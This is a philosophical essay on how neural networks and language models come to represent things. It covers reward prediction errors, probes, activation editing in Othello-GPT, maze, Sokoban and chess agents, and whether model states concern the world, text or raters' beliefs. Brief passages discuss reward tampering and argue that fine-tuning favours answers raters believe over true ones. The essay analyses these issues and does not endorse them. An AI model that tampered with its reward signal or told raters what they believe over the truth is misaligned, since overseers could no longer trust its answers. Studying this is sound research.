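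Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found a similar pattern in the midbrains of monkeys. Dopamine neurons fired more when a monkey received fruit juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a light or sound came before the juice, the neurons responded to that cue instead of the juice, and their firing dropped if the juice did not arrive.

Shea (2014) argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* that reward prediction error signals represent other representations. He counts a state as a *metarepresentation* if its correctness or satisfaction condition concerns the content of another representation. Concerning a representation in some other way is not enough. For example, if I remark that a price tag came from a dot-matrix printer, I am talking about a representation but not about its content, as I would be if I remarked that the price is higher than last week's.

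The error signal passes this test on Shea's account. It is a pushmi-pullyu representation because it has both the descriptive content that the expected reward differs from the current feedback by a certain amount and the directive content that the expectation should change in proportion.

The second trip in the table is a problem for the simpler interpretation that the signal describes only the world, and means that the outcome was better or worse than usual. Docking earned 1, as before, yet the error was 0.5. If the signal meant that docking had gone better than usual, it would be false. But it led the learner to raise the doorway's value, which was right because the stored estimate was too low.

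The device on the line also subtracts one representation from another, but the result, d, represents a distance. The difference comes from what uses the result. The wheels use d to reach the charger, so d has to match the distance to the charger. The learning rule uses δ to correct an estimate, so δ has to match the error in that estimate.

Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, extend Shea's argument to the theory that the brain is a hierarchy of models. Each model predicts the activity of the one below and receives an error signal in return. They apply Millikan's theory by treating the lower model as the producer of the error signal and the higher one as its consumer. The signal describes how wrong the prediction was, and directs the higher model to revise its expectations or change something in the world.

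On this theory of the brain, predictions also cause action. A rat that is about to press a lever predicts the sensations of pressing it, then moves to make the prediction come true. Pain and Mann conclude that the prediction at first misrepresents the lever as pressed. It would be more natural to treat the prediction as Millikan treats intentions, as describing what the rat is about to do. The prediction would then be false only if the rat failed to press the lever.

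### Values and forward models

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin have argued that someone can chase and grasp a leaf swirling in the wind without representing it. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, reply that such arguments assume that every representation works like the frog's fly detector, which responds to a present stimulus. A reinforcement learner also has values, which concern rewards it has not yet received, and *forward models*, which predict the results of possible actions. Both stand in for outcomes that don't exist yet.

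Rusanen and colleagues add that such representations succeed by maximizing reward, not by being accurate, but this overstates the contrast. After the first trip, the doorway's value was 0.5 when it should have been 1, and a robot with that estimate might choose a worse route. On a consumer-based account, the content of a value is whatever it has to match for the agent's choices to earn reward, so values can serve the goal of earning reward and still be accurate or inaccurate.

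How accurate a robot's values must be depends on what uses them. If the robot always chose the option with the highest value, doubling all its values would leave its choices unchanged, so choice alone would support only the content that one option is better than another. But the learning rule uses the actual amounts. If the doorway's value were 2 instead of 1, docking would produce an error of −1.

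Rusanen and colleagues also hold that a forward model represents the algorithm's *synthetic environment*, the formal set of situations and rewards it works with, rather than real things such as hands and leaves. That fits an agent that only ever acts in a simulation, but it fits the delivery robot less well. If the robot's model predicts that a door will open and the door is locked, the robot fails because of the real door, so the model seems to be wrong about that door.

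Philosophers also disagree about what makes something a model. One view, close to Gładziejewski's, is that a model is a representation whose structure matches that of its subject. Butlin argued in 2021 that content, not format, distinguishes models. The R-Max algorithm, which Butlin discusses elsewhere, is a useful test case. It learns the expected result of each action in each situation, stores these results in look-up tables, and uses them to calculate the rewards of possible action sequences. The tables don't look like a map, but they represent what leads to what, which seems a good reason to call them a model. A defender of the structural view could reply that the links recorded in the tables still match the links between real situations.

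Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that use models to search future possibilities are capable of a form of agency that we can reasonably call acting for reasons.

### What reward represents

According to Rusanen and colleagues, a reward signal can't be accurate or inaccurate. Sugar rewards a capuchin monkey but not a cat, because the two animals have different *reward functions*, the rules that determine how rewarding each outcome is. The reward signal doesn't indicate that sugar is present or that it is really valuable.

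On a rival view, reward signals are evidence and can mislead. In the May 2026 talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx argued that standard theory gives reward two roles that are separate in people and animals. Reward is a signal that updates the agent's values, and it is also what the agent tries to maximize. Simple inborn signals, such as those that food and injury produce, are suited to the first role. But if they also played the second, love and science would be worth pursuing only as a means to more of these signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. Acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish, are better suited to the second role, but learning such a goal seems to require something that the learner was already trying to maximize.

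The proposed solution is that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, *basic value*, which the mind tries to estimate and maximize, just as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. An agent that knows where a reward signal came from can discount it, just as someone who knows that a drawing produces an optical illusion can discount what they see. A rational agent of this kind would have no reason to tamper with its own reward signal, since doing so would only produce misleading evidence.

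Ordinary temporal-difference learning can still work on this view. Under certain assumptions, it is enough that the signal o is right on average about the basic value u of each step:

E(o | s, a, s′) = u(s, a, s′).

If docking is worth 1 and the signal is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, the errors cancel out over many trips. Systematic errors persist, so an agent whose basic value depended on healthy eating but whose signal measured sugar would learn the wrong values.

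It is hard to explain what makes an agent's values represent this hidden quantity. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivation and leaves open whether anything in the world makes values accurate. We could explain the psychology of Kurt, who tries to maximize holiness, even if nothing were holy. Such an explanation may be enough to predict what Kurt will do, but a consumer-based account also needs some condition that past successes depended on.

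In an ordinary reinforcement learning program, the only such condition appears to be the reward signal. The learning rule keeps whatever increases the signal, just as the rat with the electrode keeps pressing its lever. The signal would be evidence of something else only if another part of the system corrected the values when the signal was wrong. People seem to do this when they want a doughnut less after reading its calorie count. Engineers could build something similar, and in 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a design in which a robot learns about a person's unknown reward function and tries to maximize it.

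### Whether facts and goals arise together

Reinforcement learning programs usually represent the situation separately from the reward. A chess program might receive the positions of the pieces and a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that in people and animals the descriptive and prescriptive parts of a world model develop together from the agent's goals.

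Amir and colleagues define an *experience* as a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. If a goal ranks two distributions equally, they belong to the same *telic state*. Someone who only wants to get to the park can treat every route there as the same. If they also want coffee on the way, they have to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't. Amir and colleagues draw on the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose, as different cups do for someone who wants to drink.

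This resembles Millikan's idea that simple representations describe the world and direct action at once, but it concerns how an agent divides up its experience. It also fits the device on the line, which did not need to distinguish a charger from something worth reaching.

The proposal doesn't show that descriptions depend entirely on goals, because Amir and colleagues assume that the agent already has a fixed model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. The agent needs this model to work out how likely each experience is. Without it, the walker couldn't tell which routes pass the café. A rat that has learned a maze while looking for food can use the same knowledge when it is thirsty, provided it noticed where the water was. If it ignored everything irrelevant to food, it will have to explore the maze again.

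## Experiments on whether networks use the information they carry, 2019–2026

Training may give some of a network's activations the function of tracking a charger or predicting a reward, but it leaves no record of which ones. Researchers usually begin the search with a probe, which they train on the network's activations for many labelled inputs. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies a list of activations x by a table of weights W and converts the results into probabilities:

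p = softmax(Wx).

If the probe also succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property. But the probe is a consumer that the researchers added, and its success doesn't show that the network has a consumer of its own.

Some of that success is also easy to achieve. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, point out that information can stay the same or decrease along a causal chain but never increase. Anything a probe decodes from a middle layer was therefore already in the input, and a large enough probe might have decoded it from the input directly. This is one reason to prefer small, linear probes and to train the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

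### Sensitivity, invariance and use

Pohl and colleagues sort the evidence for neural representation into four kinds, in a later version of the account that Krakauer and William Ramsey criticized. Let r be a neural response, s the feature it may represent, and n any other feature. H(s) is the uncertainty about s, and I(s; r) is how much learning r reduces it.

- r is *sensitive* to s if it removes much of the uncertainty about s, measured by I(s; r) / H(s).
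- r is *specific* to s if s explains much of the variation in r, measured by I(s; r) / H(r).
- r is *invariant* to n if n makes no further difference to r once s is fixed, measured by 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s).
- r is *functional* if later processes use the information it carries.

The strawberry-picking robot shows how the first measure can mislead. In its training photographs, all the ripe fruit and nothing else was red, so its internal state R was perfectly sensitive to ripeness. Suppose half the strawberries in a new field are ripe, and 90% of the ripe ones and 10% of the unripe ones are red. R's sensitivity to ripeness is now about 0.53, and a probe could still predict ripeness from R with 90% accuracy. But among fruit of a single colour, R carries no information about ripeness, so its sensitivity conditional on colour is 0. The training photographs could not have revealed this, because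 fruits of the same colour never differed in ripeness.

These figures describe how the robot produces R, so they don't count against the consumer-based reading, "ripe fruit here". The fourth kind of evidence concerns the consumer, and correlations can't provide it. For example, a brain area that only picks up stray activity from r will correlate with the stimulus and with the animal's behaviour without contributing to either. Pohl and colleagues therefore think that changing r directly, while keeping the stimulus and the task the same, provides particularly valuable evidence of use.

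### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular, if it meets three criteria:

1. *Information.* The activations carry information about the property.
2. *Use.* The system uses that information to perform its task.
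3. *Misrepresentation.* The activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

A successful probe establishes that a system's activations carry information about a property. Testing whether the system uses that information requires an intervention, which Harding calls *ablate*, that makes the activations less informative about the property without changing anything else about them. If the system used the information, its output should get worse.

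It is hard to remove information about one property from a network's activations and leave the rest intact. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the activations, so Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the possible decoding methods. An ablation has to make every plausible probe for the property less certain while barely changing the predictions of probes for other properties. Without this second requirement, an edit meant to remove a noun's number might also garble the sentence's grammatical structure, and the damage would look like evidence that the network uses information about number.

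The output must also get worse in the expected way. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If ablating number changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using number to choose the verb. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the edit apparently changed something other than number.

Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting a state instead of degrading it. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects it treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then accepts the sentence, the original state misrepresented the word.

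Other philosophers have doubted that the third criterion is needed. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adopts versions of the first two but finds the third redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing, and also objects to making representation relative to a task. Harding made it relative to a task to avoid having to settle whether a language model's states are about the world or only about text.

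On a consumer-based account, the third criterion seems worth keeping, because the information a state carries doesn't determine whether the state is wrong. Baker and colleagues mention people who put on prism glasses that flip the image and then reach to the wrong side. Their visual states still carry as much information about where things are, so a new probe trained on those states could locate objects accurately. The states are wrong only in relation to the systems that control reaching, which still respond to them in the old way.

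### Matching a network to an algorithm

Harding's tests examine one property at a time. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask when a network carries out a whole algorithm. Their example is a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures, say two diamonds and then a smiling face with a frowning one, and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. In one algorithm for this task, the variable B₁ is 1 if the first pair match, the variable B₂ is 1 if the second pair match, and the answer C is "yes" when B₁ equals B₂.

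To find out whether part of a network plays the role of B₂, researchers use an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on the diamonds and the mismatched faces, for which the answer is "no". They then run it on an input with two smiling faces, copy the activations of the suspected part, and paste them into the first run. If the part does the work of B₂, the answer should change to "yes". The network implements the algorithm only if every such swap has the effect that the algorithm predicts, or

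τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. ω maps i to an intervention on the algorithm, and τ maps the network's resulting state to values of the algorithm's variables.

Trained networks rarely store B₂ in its own neurons. In one network that had learned this task, Geiger and other colleagues found no group of neurons that matched either variable, but they found both variables after rotating the space of activations, so that each variable corresponded to a combination of neurons. This raises the question of which translations from activations to variables to allow. According to Geiger and colleagues, Sutter and co-workers proved in 2025 that if any translation is allowed, any network that solves a task and meets a few mild conditions implements every algorithm for it that would fit.

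Geiger and colleagues are not very troubled by this, since even a contrived translation shows how to control the network. They add that good explanations should also predict behaviour on new inputs. If a child really uses B₂, the child should succeed with arrows that point up and down as well as with faces, and a contrived translation gives no reason to expect this. Consumer-based accounts suggest a further objection to the contrived cases. If it takes an elaborate translation to find B₂, the translation itself may be comparing the pictures, and there may be no part of the network whose function is to respond to the result.

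### Messages that no agent reads

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) had already made the need for causal tests clear in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, which reported an experiment with pairs of reinforcement learners. In each round, the two agents saw a table of their rewards for every combination of their actions, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. They never learned to communicate when the table stayed the same, but when each round used a new random table, their messages began to carry information about what they would do next.

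The receivers made almost no use of the information in the messages. In games with two actions each, changing the message had virtually no effect on the other agent's choice in 89.3% of test games, and with eight actions the figure was 99.9%. The agents were then retrained with every message replaced by a random one before it arrived, so that nothing an agent sent could affect the other. Messages still carried nearly as much information about the sender's next action (0.198, against 0.202 in the ordinary game).

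Each agent's messages varied with its actions because it used the same inner layer to choose both. Training arranged that layer according to which action was best, so this happened even when the researchers left the message weights untrained. When they gave messages a separate network, the figure fell to 0.028. The receivers lost little by ignoring the messages, because a probe could predict the other agent's action nearly as well from the reward table alone.

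Lowe and colleagues call the sender's half of communication *positive signalling* and the receiver's half *positive listening*. By their definition, an agent listens if some message makes it behave differently than a blank one would. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of the field, repeated the warning that positive signalling doesn't guarantee positive listening. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) described a listener that met the definition and succeeded more often than the 50% an agent managed without messages. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) called positive listening a relatively weak demand and proposed a stricter version. That criticism seems right, since any unfamiliar input might change an agent's behaviour slightly.

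In Millikan's terms, the 2019 messages had no consumer. They resemble the reading in the delivery robot's thermometer cell, but it is harder to notice that they are unused because they pass from one agent to another.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model learned to predict legal next moves from lists of squares, such as "A4", with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It did almost as well after training on games that left out one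 of the four opening moves, so it had not simply memorized sequences.

Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty had error rates above 20%. A probe with an extra layer reduced the error to 1.7%, but on an untrained network its error never fell below 25%. The researchers then edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. When they edited only one layer, the next layer tended to restore the original disc, so they repeated the edit in successive layers. They also tested boards that no legal game could reach.

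Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. When the researchers trained probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, accuracy reached 99.6%. They could then edit the network's representation of a square by adding a single vector to each layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) separately found a linear encoding of the board, even in a one-layer network.

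The table gives the average number of errors per board, counting both illegal moves the model predicted and legal moves it missed. The comparison column gives the same average for the unedited model's predictions, scored against the altered board.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
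| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

These results are strong evidence of use, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce exactly the moves that are legal on another board. The results also show that an edit can succeed even when its description is slightly wrong. When Black is about to move, changing a disc to "black" is the same as changing it to "mine", so either description accounts for the effect. The difference appears only over several moves, when the same vector continues to change a disc to "mine" rather than to "black". Even without that evidence, a consumer-based account would favour "mine", because the later layers have to find lines of the opponent's discs, whichever colour the opponent is playing.

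The model's representation of the board only partly explains its predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the correct moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average, so the board state still had a consumer even when the model had another way to reach the answer.

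### Editing goals and future moves

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) edited an agent that acts, whereas the Othello model only predicts moves. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

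The researchers found eleven channels (grids of activations laid out like the maze) that tracked the cheese. Raising a single activation in one of these channels could draw the agent towards the corresponding square, although there was no cheese there. This control was only partial, and worked less well for squares further from the route to the top right corner. The network evidently stored the cheese's position in several places, and other factors also influenced the agent's route. On a consumer-based account, the edited state still has roughly the content "cheese here", and is false in the same way as the monkeys' eagle call when only a cloud is overhead.

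The following year Jenner, Kapur and colleagues published *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without its usual search procedure. The network keeps a separate list of activations for each square. They ran it on a chess puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different solution, then copied the activations for one square at a time from the second run into the first. The choice of the present move was disrupted unusually strongly when they copied the activations for the square where the player's following move, after the opponent's reply, would land. A probe could predict that later move with 92% accuracy.

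They had selected puzzles in which the network found a single best line of play, so these figures don't describe ordinary positions. In 2025 Diogo Cruz extended the work and found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative lines, but that this varied greatly between positions.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its designers gave the network no model of the game and no planning procedure, but it keeps some activations from one moment to the next and can update them several times before it moves.

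Linear probes could read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together these directions formed a route that the agent had not yet taken. The researchers then added the probes' vectors at selected squares to mark out a longer route than the one the agent would have chosen, and they could steer the agent along it. The readable plans emerged in training at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time before moving.

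Later in 2025, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues analysed a similar network in *Path channels and plan extension kernels*. They traced the plans to particular channels and found connections that extend a path forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Where a path meets an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase its last steps. These findings support the earlier interpretation and also identify parts of the network that use a partial plan to build the rest.

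Suppose an edit makes the network register a leftward push at a certain square. On Shea's definitions this state has directive content, roughly "push the box left from here", because producing that push is how states of its kind help the agent to solve levels. It has descriptive content too. The connections that extend the path rely on the box arriving at the next square to the left, much as the balancing muscles rely on the arm's going up. The state is therefore a pushmi-pullyu representation and resembles what Millikan says about intentions, since what the agent is to do is also what it will do. (It would probably pass Ward's test as well, because the agent can walk round to the far side of the box by different routes.)

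If the agent follows the longer route, the edited state is both satisfied and true. Unlike the edits to Othello-GPT and the maze agent, this edit makes the agent perform worse without making it misrepresent anything. This is a problem for Harding's third test, which corrects a state by moving it towards the property's true label, because the label here is what the agent will do, and the edit changes that. A version of the test for plans would need to look for instructions that the agent fails to carry out, perhaps because it has planned a push through a wall.

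The state might instead represent the push as the best one available. On this interpretation, the state that marks the longer route is false. The probes can't rule this interpretation out, because a trained agent mostly does whatever it rates highest. To decide between the interpretations, researchers would need to know whether later parts of the network compare the strengths of rival pushes or simply carry out the marked one.

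### Planned rhymes

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model plans ahead, even though it produces text one word or fragment at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model's next line compared his hunger to a starving rabbit's.

The researchers had trained a second network to break the model's activations down into many *features*, which they labelled by the texts in which each was active. At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote one that led up to "green", although this didn't rhyme. Across 25 poems, the model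 ended the line with the word whose feature they had added about 70% of the time.

The edit changed not only the final word but also the earlier words of the line, which now suited the new ending. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), tried the same task on a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, and found that it produced rhymes without planning them.

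In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticize researchers for using "feature" to mean both something inside a model and the property it stands for, confusing the vehicle with its content. They also note that the number and fineness of the features depend on the experimenters' choices. The label "rabbit" was given to a vehicle based on the texts that activate it, so it may not describe the vehicle's content. In the poem, the vehicle's consumer is whatever chooses the words of the next line, so the content is more like "end this line with *rabbit*", and nothing in the experiment requires that content to be about an animal.

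### Moving a state from one model to another

If an activation pattern gets its content from its consumers, it is unclear what happens to that content when someone moves the pattern to a different network. In November 2026, Cárdenas Piepereit reported an attempt to move patterns between small open models in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*. Cárdenas Piepereit first trained a network to convert one model's activations into those another model would have for the same question. For three pairs of models, the converted pattern was closest to the correct one of 20 candidates 45–50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

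The next step was to insert the converted pattern into the second model while it answered a blank prompt. A trial succeeded if the resulting text was closer to the original question than to the other 19, measured by the second model's activations. From Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, 7 of 30 trials succeeded, and none did when the inserted pattern came from the wrong question. No trials succeeded for the two pairs that ended in Mistral-7B, even though their patterns had converted equally well. The positive result only just reached significance (p = 0.047 after correction) and rests on ten questions with three trials each, so a few favourable questions could account for most of it.

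The text seldom answered the question. A question about the square of 9 led to a calculation of the area of a triangle, and one about the wheels of a bicycle led to a passage on how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the experiment transferred a representation's vehicle but not its content. This caution about shared meaning is sensible, but the conclusion doesn't quite fit the method, because the conversion produced a new pattern suited to Phi-3-mini and did not transfer the original vehicle. At most, it transferred some information about the kind of question. On a consumer-based account, the new pattern means whatever Phi-3-mini's later layers normally use such patterns for, and the bicycle example suggests something as coarse as "a question about counting parts".

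### How a successful edit can mislead

Several of these experiments ran into the problem that an edit can change a network's behaviour because it is unusual, and not because of any information it adds or removes. Cárdenas Piepereit found that replacing the activation at a prompt's first position ruined everything the model wrote afterwards, whatever the replacement was. Lowe and colleagues warned against testing for communication by setting the messages to zero, because networks may fail on any unusual input, even if the messages were useless.

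A subtler kind of error produces exactly the behaviour that the experimenter predicted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Suppose a network controls the delivery robot and has two activations, a and b. The first registers the temperature, at −1 on warm days and 1 on cold ones, and nothing reads it. The second is always 0 in normal running, but the robot would drive to its dock if b ever rose to 1. An engineer suspects that the robot docks early in cold weather and investigates the direction

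v = (1, 1) / √2.

A probe along v tells warm days from cold ones perfectly, because b never varies. On a warm day the state is (−1, 0), and on a cold day it is (1, 0). The engineer now gives the warm state the value along v that it would have on a cold day, and leaves the rest unchanged:

(−1, 0) + √2 · v = (0, 1).

The robot drives to its dock. The probe succeeded and the intervention had the expected result, so the engineer may conclude that the robot uses the temperature. But the edit worked by raising b, which the temperature never does. Harding's check on other properties might not expose the mistake, because a probe trained on normal states cannot learn what b does. Copying the whole state from a cold day would expose it, because the copied state, (1, 0), leaves the robot on its rounds.

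An edit should not be rejected, though, just because it puts a network in a new state. The Othello boards that no legal game can reach were new to the model, yet its predictions for them were accurate. Millikan's mapping rule, which also covers dances that no bee has danced before, helps to explain why these boards differ from b = 1. Each board is a new combination of squares that are mine, yours or empty, and the later layers learned to respond to all three. No such rule covers b = 1, because the network never produced that value in training, so nothing in it could acquire the function of responding to it.

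## What the states of language models are about, 2023–2026

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model nearly always outputs "Paris". Suppose a probe finds an activation pattern that correlates with this answer, and replacing the pattern makes the model output "Rome". The pattern then carries information that later layers use, but its content could be any of three things: that Paris is the capital of France, that the word "Paris" usually comes next, or that people believe Paris is the capital. The model would output "Paris" in each case, so the experiment can't show whether the pattern is about a city, text or people's beliefs.

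The three contents differ in truth value only when people are wrong or write something other than what they believe. Most philosophers who have tried to choose between them ask which condition past successes depended on, as they did with the frog. For a language model, those successes occurred in training.

### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 Stevan Harnad described an older version of the problem, in which a learner who knows no language has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols, and nothing connects them to what they stand for. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models. In their example, a very intelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways and learns the statistical patterns in their messages. It then cuts the cable and answers one of them itself. The octopus has no way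 to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't understand the messages it sends.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how a model's vectors, the lists of numbers it computes with, could be about anything in the world independently of how people interpret them. Researchers use the word "grounding" for linking a word to sensory images, to other words, to what a conversation partner takes it to mean, or to entries in a database. Each of these links connects one representation to another, whose own content then needs explaining. Coelho Mollo and Millière focus on *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about. They don't claim that models understand language or have minds.

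From existing theories of content, they take these conditions for a state to be about a feature of the world:

- the state carries information about that feature;
- the system uses the state because of that information;
- selection or learning favoured the state for carrying the information, which makes carrying it the state's function.

This is closer to Shea's infotel semantics than to Millikan's theory, because it requires the state to carry information. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's states can carry information about the world indirectly, since people's dealings with the world shape what they write. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend entirely on what others have told them. The selection condition is harder to meet, but Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two arguments that models can meet it.

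### The argument from fine-tuning

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it on human preferences. In the simplest case that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, raters compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one, and training then makes the chosen answers more probable. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that meets the three conditions is about a feature of the world.
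2. Text gives a model's states information about the world, and the model uses some of this information to produce its answers.
3. Fine-tuning for accuracy favours states whose information about the world makes the answers true.
4. Those states therefore acquire the function of carrying that information.
5. So some states of fine-tuned models are about the world.

The conclusion doesn't require the model to be right every time, since a state can fail to perform its function.

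Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objected that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure and doesn't explain why language models are so impressive. It would be odd if it made the difference between having content and having none. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that these are separate questions, because simple animals can have states with content and a very capable system might have none. Their reply is convincing, though it has a surprising consequence. Suppose that one model goes through both stages of training, and another, by an extraordinary coincidence, ends up with exactly the same weights after predicting text alone. The two would give the same answers, but the second would lack whatever content the first gained from fine-tuning. (A model that got these weights at random, like a chance replica of a person, would at first represent nothing.)

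In practice, raters see answers to only a tiny share of the questions a model can answer. If nobody asked about Poland during fine-tuning, it is unclear how the state behind the model's answer about Warsaw could have acquired a new function. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains where the fine-tuning emphasized accuracy. They could extend it with Millikan's idea of a mapping rule, which also covers new signals. If fine-tuning favoured a general way of storing and retrieving capitals, the state for Warsaw would get its function from belonging to the family of states that work this way.

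### The argument from pre-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that learning to predict text, the stage known as pre-training, can sometimes be enough:

1. In some domains, an underlying situation limits what the text can say next, and the text can describe each situation in many ways.
2. A network with limited capacity predicts such text better by keeping track of the situation than by memorizing sentences.
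3. Training therefore favours states that carry information about the situation, and later layers use them.
4. Those states meet the three conditions, so they are about the situation.

To illustrate the second premise, suppose a collection of text gives the capitals of 200 countries in 50 different phrasings. A network could memorize all 10,000 sentences, or it could store 200 pairs and 50 phrasings, which is only 250 items. But the pairs might be pairs of words, such as "Poland" and "Warsaw", rather than facts about a country and a city, and efficient storage doesn't favour either.

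Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is Othello-GPT, which learned to predict legal moves and came to keep track of the board. It is good evidence for the second and third premises. It helps less with the case of Warsaw, because a list of moves completely determines the position on an Othello board, while Poland could change its capital without changing anything people have already written. The training games were also random sequences of legal moves, so there needn't have been any board apart from the lists.

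Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire a function temporarily, from examples in its prompt. A prompt might pair colour words with the numbers screens use to display those colours, and the model would adjust its processing to fit the pairs. This seems the weakest of their proposals, since success doesn't cause the adjustment to persist afterwards. In a 2026 post on the paper's publication, they describe the whole argument from pre-training as more tentative than the one from fine-tuning.

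### What training selected for

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, challenges both arguments. It concludes that the states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning then redirects these states towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's judgements of a model's answers. Both papers use theories on which a state's selection history fixes its function and its function helps to fix its content, but they disagree about what training selected the states for.

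The case that a language model's states are about co-occurrence statistics is strong for most pre-training, which rewards the model for giving a high probability to whatever word came next. Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that this training does nothing to discourage a false continuation of a sentence if it is the likeliest one.

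Fine-tuning is more difficult. One common method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the model to reduce

L = −log σ(β [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))]).

The rater preferred answer a and rejected answer b. π is the probability the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before fine-tuning. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model keeps to its earlier behaviour. An answer's truth affects L only through the rater's choice.

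That alone doesn't settle the matter. Food explains why frogs with good detectors had more offspring, even though a count of offspring doesn't include any information about food either. Williams argues similarly that the truth of a model's answers helps explain which answers fine-tuning preserves.

But suppose that raters judge 1,000 answers and are mistaken about 20 of the questions. A model that always gives the true answer gets their approval 980 times, while one that always gives the answer they believe gets it 1,000 times. Training therefore favours the answer raters believe when it differs from the true one. Millikan's reasoning that the frog's state is about food then suggests that a state shaped by fine-tuning is about what raters believe. Shea's example of the child who learns to clap supports the same conclusion, because the function of the clapping is to make a parent smile.

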